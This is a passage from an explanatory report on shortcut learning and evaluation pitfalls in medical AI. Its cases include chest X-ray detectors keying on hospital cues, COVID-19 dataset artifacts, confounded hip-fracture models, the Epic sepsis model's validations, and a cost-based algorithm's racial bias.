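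Training and testing at a single hospital may not remove the problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had bought scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air appearing white. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

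### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

In the pneumonia study, the hospital predicted the label imperfectly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on data in which the source predicted the label perfectly, because all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such detectors to see what the detectors had learned.

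The researchers assembled two datasets. The first imitated the published ones. Its 408 positive images came from a public repository, which had taken most of them from figures in scientific papers. Its negative images were the NIH X-rays. The second dataset was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain, although the negative images all came from one hospital and from a different period than the positive ones. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

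In the 2020 preprint of the study, DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from the training source. On the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, losing 47% and 60% of their margin above chance. Training on the supposedly fairer dataset did not prevent the drop. The preprint describes the networks trained on the first dataset as losing half of their predictive performance. An article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, says that accuracy fell by half, which is a different claim.

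Other explanations did not account for the drop. Simpler networks had the same gap, and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the data mattered much more than changing the network's design. The researchers also considered whether the two datasets defined the disease differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs, whereas images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

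To identify the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first used heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. They also trained a second type of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, but also the markers and the borders. The original detectors usually classified the altered images as the new class, so the changes must have included features that the detectors used.

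They then edited images by hand. Replacing the marker in one negative image with one from a positive image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to just under 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image also raised the score, apparently because patients in the positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

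In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained one network on COVIDx, a public dataset assembled from several sources, and another on images from Henry Ford Health, an American health system. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals during the same months. The table shows the AUCs on held-out images and on three external collections, from the University of Wisconsin, from Spain and from a group of American institutions.

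| Training data | Held-out test | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone who compared only the held-out scores would have picked the network that barely worked elsewhere. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the two training sets differ in other ways, but Zhang and colleagues also looked for specific cues. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, changed the contrast or sharpness of a random half, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. This training teaches the network nothing about disease, so if it can separate the positive from the negative images in a COVID-19 dataset, the two groups must differ in contrast or sharpness. On COVIDx, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 on the three external collections.

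Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, including the lungs, so no heat map would have made these differences obvious, and cropping the image to the lungs wouldn't remove them.

### When a drop has an innocent explanation

A detector can score lower at a new hospital even if it doesn't use a shortcut, because the mix of severe and mild cases may be different there. Suppose a detector recognises the disease itself, with an AUC of 0.95 for severe cases and 0.75 for mild ones, measured against the same healthy patients. Its overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. At a hospital where 80% of cases are severe, that is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. At one where only 20% are severe, it is 0.79.

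Labels can differ between hospitals too. At Mount Sinai, the label "pneumonia" applied whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than in the other two collections. Performance can also drop within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 network whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

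Matching helps separate these explanations. In the example, researchers could select cases at the second hospital so that 80% were severe, as at the first hospital. If the AUC returned to 0.91, the mix of patients would explain the drop. If it stayed at 0.79, the researchers would have to look for another cause, such as a shortcut.

Researchers can also test the model within one hospital by matching patients with and without the disease on every recorded feature that might serve as a cue, such as the scanner and the department. The images and labels still come from the same place, but the matched cues no longer predict the label. If the model's score falls sharply on these patients, the model probably depended on those cues.

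Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which were labelled as showing a fracture. The dataset also included five facts about each patient, such as age, body mass index and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the process of care. From the images alone, their models predicted the scanner (AUC 1.00), whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) and whether there was a fracture (AUC 0.78).

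The test images included 207 with a fracture. For each of these, the researchers chose one without a fracture, first at random and then with progressively stricter matching.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and care variables | 0.52 |

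After full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval for the AUC 0.46–0.58). It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of patient who breaks a hip and the care such patients receive, but not the fracture. Matching only on age and sex, as many studies do, would have revealed almost none of this. The researchers tested the model only on Mount Sinai's patients, so there is no external AUC for comparison.

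Matching may make the task harder for any detector, because an elderly patient who has fallen and is in pain may have an abnormal-looking hip without a fracture. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching. This suggests that matching doesn't necessarily lower the score of a model that finds fractures, although fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide.

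The differences between the models also limit how far the Mount Sinai result applies to other systems. The Mount Sinai researchers shrank each image to 299 × 299 pixels, used features from a network trained on everyday photographs, kept only ten summary numbers per image, and had 572 training images with fractures. The Adelaide team had more examples and used a second network to locate the hip, so the detector could examine that area at high resolution. A model that can't detect a fracture has little to learn from except the circumstances. The Mount Sinai study shows that a respectable AUC can come entirely from such circumstances, but it doesn't show that hip-fracture detectors usually work this way.

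Badgeley and colleagues also measured the effect of counting the same evidence twice, which is the danger with surgical ink. They combined the image model's output with the five patient variables as if the two were independent, as a doctor who didn't know what the model used might do. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but AUC depends only on how the patients are ranked, so it would not change if a doctor kept the same ranking but became far too confident about a patient whose age had counted twice.

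### When the second hospital shares the cue

A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass external validation, because many links between cue and label are similar across hospitals. Hospitals generally use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to associate these machines with pneumonia, and such a network might do well at many hospitals.

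The COVID-19 study gives some evidence of this. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from hospitals they had not trained on. Patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since about half disappeared on new data and some of the rest could come from shared cues. The second part of this argument is less secure because, although they showed that the shared cues were available and that the detectors responded to position, they did not measure how much of the remaining AUC depended on those cues.

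An external test can also mislead if it combines several sites. When Zech and colleagues added the Indiana images to their pooled test, the AUC of the network trained on both hospitals rose from 0.931 to 0.934, although its AUC in Indiana alone was 0.815. Almost none of the Indiana patients had pneumonia, so a network could raise its pooled AUC by ranking them below Mount Sinai's patients. Reporting a separate AUC for each hospital avoids this problem.

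Even a separate AUC for each hospital doesn't show whether a chosen threshold will work there. A model could rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still flag far too many people at one. Kelly and colleagues cite a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity at the same threshold varied from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

### Patients without a chest drain

If every hospital shares the cue, the useful comparison is between groups of patients within a hospital. In the best-known example, the cue is a chest drain, or chest tube, which reveals that a collapsed lung has been treated. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays to reproduce a well-known published detector. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87,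 about the same as the original's.

A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. He then checked every test image of a collapsed lung and found that 80% showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Among patients the network flagged, the share who had a collapsed lung was 90% for those with a drain and 60% for those without.

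These figures can't all refer to the same comparison patients, because the weighting rule above would then combine AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 into an overall AUC of 0.91, not 0.87. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, since the gap between the groups is large, but the exact size of the gap depends on how the researchers divided the patients without a collapsed lung.

A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually much less dangerous once treated, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the patients who needed the software least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 76 of 80 collapsed lungs with a drain and 8 of 20 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it would be 40% in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. If a new version finds 79 of the 80 and only 6 of the 20, overall sensitivity rises to 85%, and the developers would probably adopt it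 even though sensitivity for untreated patients falls to 30%.

A difference between subgroups doesn't by itself prove that the network used the drain. Collapses in patients without a drain might be smaller and harder to see, in which case even a network that ignored drains would miss more of them. Researchers could check by testing the network on patients whose lungs have not collapsed but who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. If it flagged many of them, the drain would be the likely cause. Whatever the explanation, the low score in untreated patients is a problem for a hospital deciding whether to use the software.

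Other results from the same paper illustrate causes unrelated to shortcuts. The Adelaide hip-fracture model, which passed the matching test, had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but only 90.0% for subtle fractures. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the AUC for detecting an abnormality was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were labeled "abnormal", so faulty labels may explain much of that difference.

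Finding the right subgroups is the hard part, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do it. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but they can test only the groups they think of. They can review a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group or fail to see what its members have in common. They can also use software to group images that the network represents in similar ways, then look for a group with many errors.

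The third approach worked for the collapsed lungs. In the group with the most errors, 17% of the images contained a drain, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest. It failed for the bone and joint X-rays because the high-error and low-error groups contained almost the same proportions of hardware and degenerative disease.

Hospital records seldom contain the information needed to find these subgroups. Databases commonly include age and sex, but nobody had recorded which of the NIH patients had a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to look for subgroups when such information is missing, and notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always follow the recorded categories. A developer could break down results by age, sex and hospital, find no problem and still miss failures among untreated patients.

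### Estimating performance without outside data

Many developers have no access to another hospital's data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, suggest a way to estimate without it how much a model's score will drop at other hospitals. They train and test the model as usual. Then they randomly shuffle the pixels of each X-ray, the moments of each heart recording, or the words and letters of each document, and train the same kind of model on the result.

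No doctor could make a diagnosis from a shuffled X-ray. All that survives is the mixture of light and dark pixels, which depends partly on the scanner and its settings. If a model can still predict the label, the researchers attribute its success to shortcuts and subtract it:

estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

A model that scores 0.5 on shuffled data has learned nothing from it, so the formula leaves its ordinary score unchanged. Ong Ly and colleagues tried the method on 13 datasets with more than 200,000 patients. The table shows some of their results, which may differ by 0.01 from the values the formula gives because of rounding.

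| Training data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Heart recordings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The second figure slightly understates the typical error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Ignoring direction, the estimates were off by about 0.05 on average, which is still much better than the ordinary AUC. For the Stanford X-rays, however, the ordinary AUC of 0.79 was closer to the true value than the estimate was, and for the heart recordings the estimate was far too low.

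The task was to predict from a patient's discharge summary whether they would return to hospital within 30 days. Putting the words and letters in random order destroys a summary's meaning but doesn't change its length, so the model given shuffled summaries may have relied partly on length.

The formula assumes that everything a model can learn from shuffled data is a shortcut, that the ordinary model relies on it fully, and that it will be useless elsewhere. The researchers checked the last assumption by testing the shuffled models on shuffled data from other hospitals, where the average AUC was only 0.52. The assumption that the ordinary model relies fully on the shortcut is more doubtful. A model that detects metal hips, one of the researchers' examples, may not use the scanner's settings because the hips are so obvious, even if another model could have used those settings. The formula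 would then subtract points for a shortcut the model did not use.

The estimate can also err in the other direction. Raising a patient's shoulders in the picture hardly changes the mix of light and dark pixels, so shuffling would hide the position cue that the COVID-19 detectors responded to. Ong Ly and colleagues therefore warn that their estimate is not a guaranteed minimum. It is most useful as a warning. If a model scores 0.80 on scrambled X-rays, its developer has good reason to distrust its score of 0.99 on intact ones, even if the exact correction is unknown.

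### Scanner signatures in pretrained features

Pooling data from two hospitals did not eliminate the bias in this study, and pretraining doesn't necessarily remove it either. A foundation model is a large pretrained network meant for many tasks. Its embeddings may contain information about which hospital the data came from, and every diagnostic system built on them can then use that cue.

In the hip-fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues found that hip X-rays clustered by scanner even in the embeddings of a network trained only on everyday photographs. The scanner model explained 59% of the variation along the main direction in which the embeddings differed, and it was the best predictor of eight of the ten main directions. In the pneumonia study, too, the hospital accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did. These networks are much smaller than current medical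 foundation models and had far less medical training, so their results can't show how strong the signatures are in newer models.

Artificial images can also have features that reveal their source. Zhang and colleagues applied their contrast detector to X-rays from RoentGen, a model trained on real X-rays from Boston to generate new ones from written descriptions. The generated X-rays looked convincing, but the detector separated them from real Boston X-rays with an AUC of 0.05, which is equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed. A developer who used generated images to make up for a shortage of positive cases could therefore recreate the problem of the early COVID-19 datasets.

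A probe could reveal a hospital signature in a foundation model's embeddings without showing whether a diagnosis depends on it. The experiment with different rates of pneumonia suggests a way to test this. Developers could leave the embeddings unchanged and train two diagnostic classifiers on them, one using data in which the disease is equally common at two hospitals and the other using data in which it is concentrated at one of them, then compare the classifiers at a third hospital. If the second classifier did clearly worse there, the hospital signature would have affected the diagnosis. The test would need far more than 39 cases at the third hospital for a clear result.

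## What systems in clinical use have shown

Most of the models discussed so far never affected anyone's care, because researchers tested them on stored data. The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, sends alerts to staff at hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, so hospitals want to identify sepsis before it is obvious.

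Epic Systems, whose medical records software many hospitals use, released the model in 2018. The original version is a logistic regression that converts facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff receive an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

### The sepsis model at one health system

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had not contributed to the model's development. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

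At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709 (67%), and about one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich), the company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, and that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses who want fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

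The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Michigan's hospital committee had also chosen 6 for its alerts, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. Another study of the model, quoted by EHRIntelligence, found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many patients and delayed detection. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fairer, although they would have benefited only if staff still took the alerts seriously after dozens of false ones.

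Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how sepsis was labelled. According to the University of Michigan's article, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had in essence trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He added that Epic's analysis used a different definition and wasn't wrong.

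### Scores from before doctors suspected sepsis

If doctors' actions determine the time assigned to a label and are also inputs to the model's score, the model can do well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score within a given period, then repeated this with progressively stricter periods.

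| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate blood tests, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Blood culture orders had the largest effect on the AUC, which was 0.53 for scores from before the first culture order and 0.61 for scores from before the first order for fluids.

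An invented example shows how such a model can look accurate and still be useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 40 of the 50 and for 60 of the other 950, and the software flags everyone who has an order. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 890/950, or 94%. Because the software has only two possible outputs, its AUC is the average of these two figures, 0.87. But the doctors already suspect an infection in every patient the software flags, and it flags none of the ten they overlooked. Before the first order, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

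The order has the same role here as the 4 am blood test in the Boston records. But the real model's AUC also fell for other reasons. One is that a record contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To estimate the effect of having less information, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. Having less information may therefore explain more than half of the fall in the Epic model's AUC.

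Some of the first fall, from 0.87 to 0.62, may come from the method. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so they had much longer to reach a high score. Counting only scores from before sepsis cut their median to 5 hours, which would have produced a fall even if the scores varied at random.

Whatever the cause, before clinicians acted, the score did not help a hospital tell which patients would develop sepsis.

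### Does the alert help patients anyway?

An Epic spokesperson replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Such results would matter more than any AUC, since an alert could save lives by prompting staff who already suspect sepsis to act faster.

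The evidence for fewer deaths is weak, though. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trace the 44% to a study that identified sepsis from billing codes and compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. They point out that a hospital trying to improve its sepsis care may also detect more mild cases. Suppose it records 100 cases and 20 deaths one year. The next year, staff pay more attention and record 40 additional mild cases, but deaths stay at 20. The odds of death fall by a third, from 20:80 to 20:120.

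The evidence on antibiotics is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when the hospital used the model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied it at four US health systems that were using its alerts. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. It therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than the original did.

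Dutta and colleagues tested it at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, where it produced scores that staff did not see. Its AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order, so their conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not significantly decline is too strong. Another measure, which usually rises when sepsis is more common among the patients tested, went up at the same time, so the restriction may have left a smaller group of sicker, more similar patients, who are harder to rank.

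Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also ran the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it for them. They compared the usual way of evaluating the model, which uses one high score per stay, with a test of individual scores over time.

| Study | Stays or visits | AUC, one score per stay | AUC, individual scores |
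|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The first study tested whether each score predicted sepsis within 12 hours, while the other two used 8 hours. Tuttle and colleagues' lower figure may partly reflect the lack of retraining. They also averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission. At their hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were highest in the first two hours. If researchers pool scores from all hours, a model can raise its AUC by giving new arrivals higher scores than patients who have been in hospital for days. Comparing patients at the same hour after admission removes this advantage, just as reporting a separate AUC for each hospital does in X-ray studies.

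False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged at the four health systems developed sepsis. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a value that suits one hospital may be wrong for another.

An alert can also come before the official onset of sepsis but too late to change treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the new version. Dutta and colleagues reported a median warning time of 3.4 hours at the threshold they considered best balanced. But clinicians who read a prepared case may recognise sepsis earlier than they would on a busy ward.

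### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

Sometimes a model's predictions reflect the effects of treatment that isn't among its inputs. In the 1990s, researchers including Rich Caruana trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could have used the predictions to decide whom to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on one dataset.

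Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The rule correctly described the data. Caruana (2017) explains that patients with asthma died less often because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

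Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients overall but only 5% of those with asthma, because they receive intensive care. With ordinary care, 20% of them would die. The records contain only the 5% rate, so a model trained on them will rank patients with asthma among the safest. A hospital that sends home the patients ranked safest will expose those with asthma to the 20% risk. External validation would not catch the fault if doctors elsewhere also treat these patients intensively. The link between asthma and survival would fail only once hospitals acted on the prediction and withheld intensive care.

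The team decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The networks had probably learned the asthma pattern, because they had trained on the same data, though the team had not shown this. The team also could not read the networks to check for other patterns of this kind.

Later work suggests that the caution was justified. A generalised additive model (GAM) calculates risk as a sum of separate contributions:

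log-odds of death = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

Researchers can plot each contribution, see how it affects the prediction and change it if necessary. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk about this work, reports that a GAM also linked a history of chest pain or heart disease to lower risk. The original team had not known about these patterns because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either condition. A readable model therefore reveals only the patterns it has learned, and a network trained on the same data may contain others.

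According to the abstract, GAMs also appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. If so, hospitals need not give up accuracy to get a readable model. This is more plausible for records of named facts, such as age and asthma, than for X-rays, because a single pixel has no medical meaning that a doctor could check.

A doctor can edit the model to remove the apparent benefit of asthma, but the data can't show how many of these patients would have died with ordinary care. Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. The insurer wants to know what will happen under the care patients usually receive, whereas the doctor is deciding what care to give.

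### Predicting cost instead of illness

The asthma model was trained on the right label, death, but learned a pattern that would have misled doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial program that predicted its label accurately, but whose label was a badly chosen proxy.

Health systems used the program to choose patients with complex needs for additional help, and programs of this type affected millions of people. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study from SCAN Health Plan, describes these predictions as accurate for both Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably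 sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Two patients might have the same poorly controlled diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and his costs $7,000. A program that predicts costs perfectly and selects everyone above $10,000 will select only the first patient. It would pass even a separate test for each racial group, as long as the tests compared its predictions with cost.

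Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with measures other than the label, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. To correct it, the developers needed to change the label from cost to health.

### How everyday use hides errors

In each of these cases, researchers went back over the records to find the fault. Using a system every day may help hospitals notice its errors sooner, but it can also keep those errors out of the record.

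If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital has to wait at least 30 days to check each prediction, which can delay the discovery of a fault. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also checking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival, because a drop in performance there could give early warning. This works only if the model's faults affect both outcomes. A model that detects doctors' concern might predict deaths in the first few days very well, because many of those patients were visibly ill, but do worse on later, unexpected deaths.

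Other outcomes are never recorded because nobody looks for them. In the second clinic from the worked example, the software flags 100 of the 200 patients who need urgent review and 400 of the other 800. If staff examine only the 500 flagged patients, they find 100 who need urgent review. The other 100 who need it go home, and the records don't show that they were missed. Sensitivity calculated from these records is 100%, although the true figure is 50%.

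The clinic knows about its 400 false alarms but not its missed cases. To estimate the number missed, staff could examine 100 randomly chosen patients from the 500 without a flag. They would find about 20 in need, which suggests about 100 among all 500. This requires extra work, and rarer conditions require larger samples.

Researchers at Michigan could count the 1,709 missed cases because they applied a definition of sepsis to every patient's record. That approach can still miss cases. A patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, so the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues leaves out anyone whose sepsis was never treated, as they acknowledge. A patient whom both the software and the staff missed would count as a correct negative.

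Staff also correct errors without recording them. A doctor who sees that an unflagged patient is ill will usually begin treatment. In 85% of sepsis stays at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so a hospital could treat most patients promptly and achieve good outcomes through its doctors' skill, even if its software were useless. This protection weakens if doctors come to rely on the software. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes "automation bias", in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct.

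### When alerts change the outcomes

An alert can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 from deteriorating. The record then shows 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, so the software seems to be right 20% of the time instead of 60%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions". If developers retrained the software on these records, it could learn that patients like these are at low risk, which would recreate the asthma problem.

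The effect can also make software look more accurate than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the record may now show sepsis, and the alert will count as correct.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They give two reasons to think the effect was small: the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. But if the old alerts already prompted such orders, the rate could have stayed the same even though both versions affected it. The silent tests are better evidence because their alerts could not have influenced care. The new version's AUCs in those tests were 0.89 and 0.86, within the range found at the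 four health systems, so this effect probably doesn't explain its good results.

Hospitals can't always run a silent test. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. If an ethics committee agreed, such a hospital could withhold the alerts from a randomly chosen group of patients and compare them with the other patients. That would show both whether the alerts helped and whether the scores were accurate.

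### What monitoring requires

A hospital can monitor some things, such as the number of alerts, without waiting for outcomes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses were receiving too many. The increase could have meant that the model was failing on a new kind of patient, or that more patients were seriously ill. Somebody has to examine the patients to find out which, because either would raise the number of alerts.

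*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. None maintained the performance measured before deployment. Calibration (how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of an outcome) drifted in all four, often before other changes became detectable. This supports regular checks, but drift need not come from a shortcut, and a shortcut can go undetected for years if the cue it relies on remains stable.

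*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends continuous monitoring, including for small groups of patients. Developers should decide in advance how large a decline in performance will trigger changes to the model. They should find the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy, and repeat every pre-deployment test after changing the model.

The checklist also describes the "predetermined change control plan" used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer describes the intended changes to a model in advance, including how they will be made, and can then make those changes without a new application for approval each time. This makes it easier to correct a known fault, but doesn't by itself reveal faults.

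### How little the public record contains

Dutta and colleagues describe Epic's sepsis model as perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in healthcare, yet outside evidence appeared slowly. The Michigan validation came three years after the model's release, and the test on scores from before treatment came three years after that. The multicentre study of the second version also took more than three years to appear. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures that Epic gave Wong, Currey and colleagues, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Their study covered nine hospitals, all in health systems with researchers willing to test the model.

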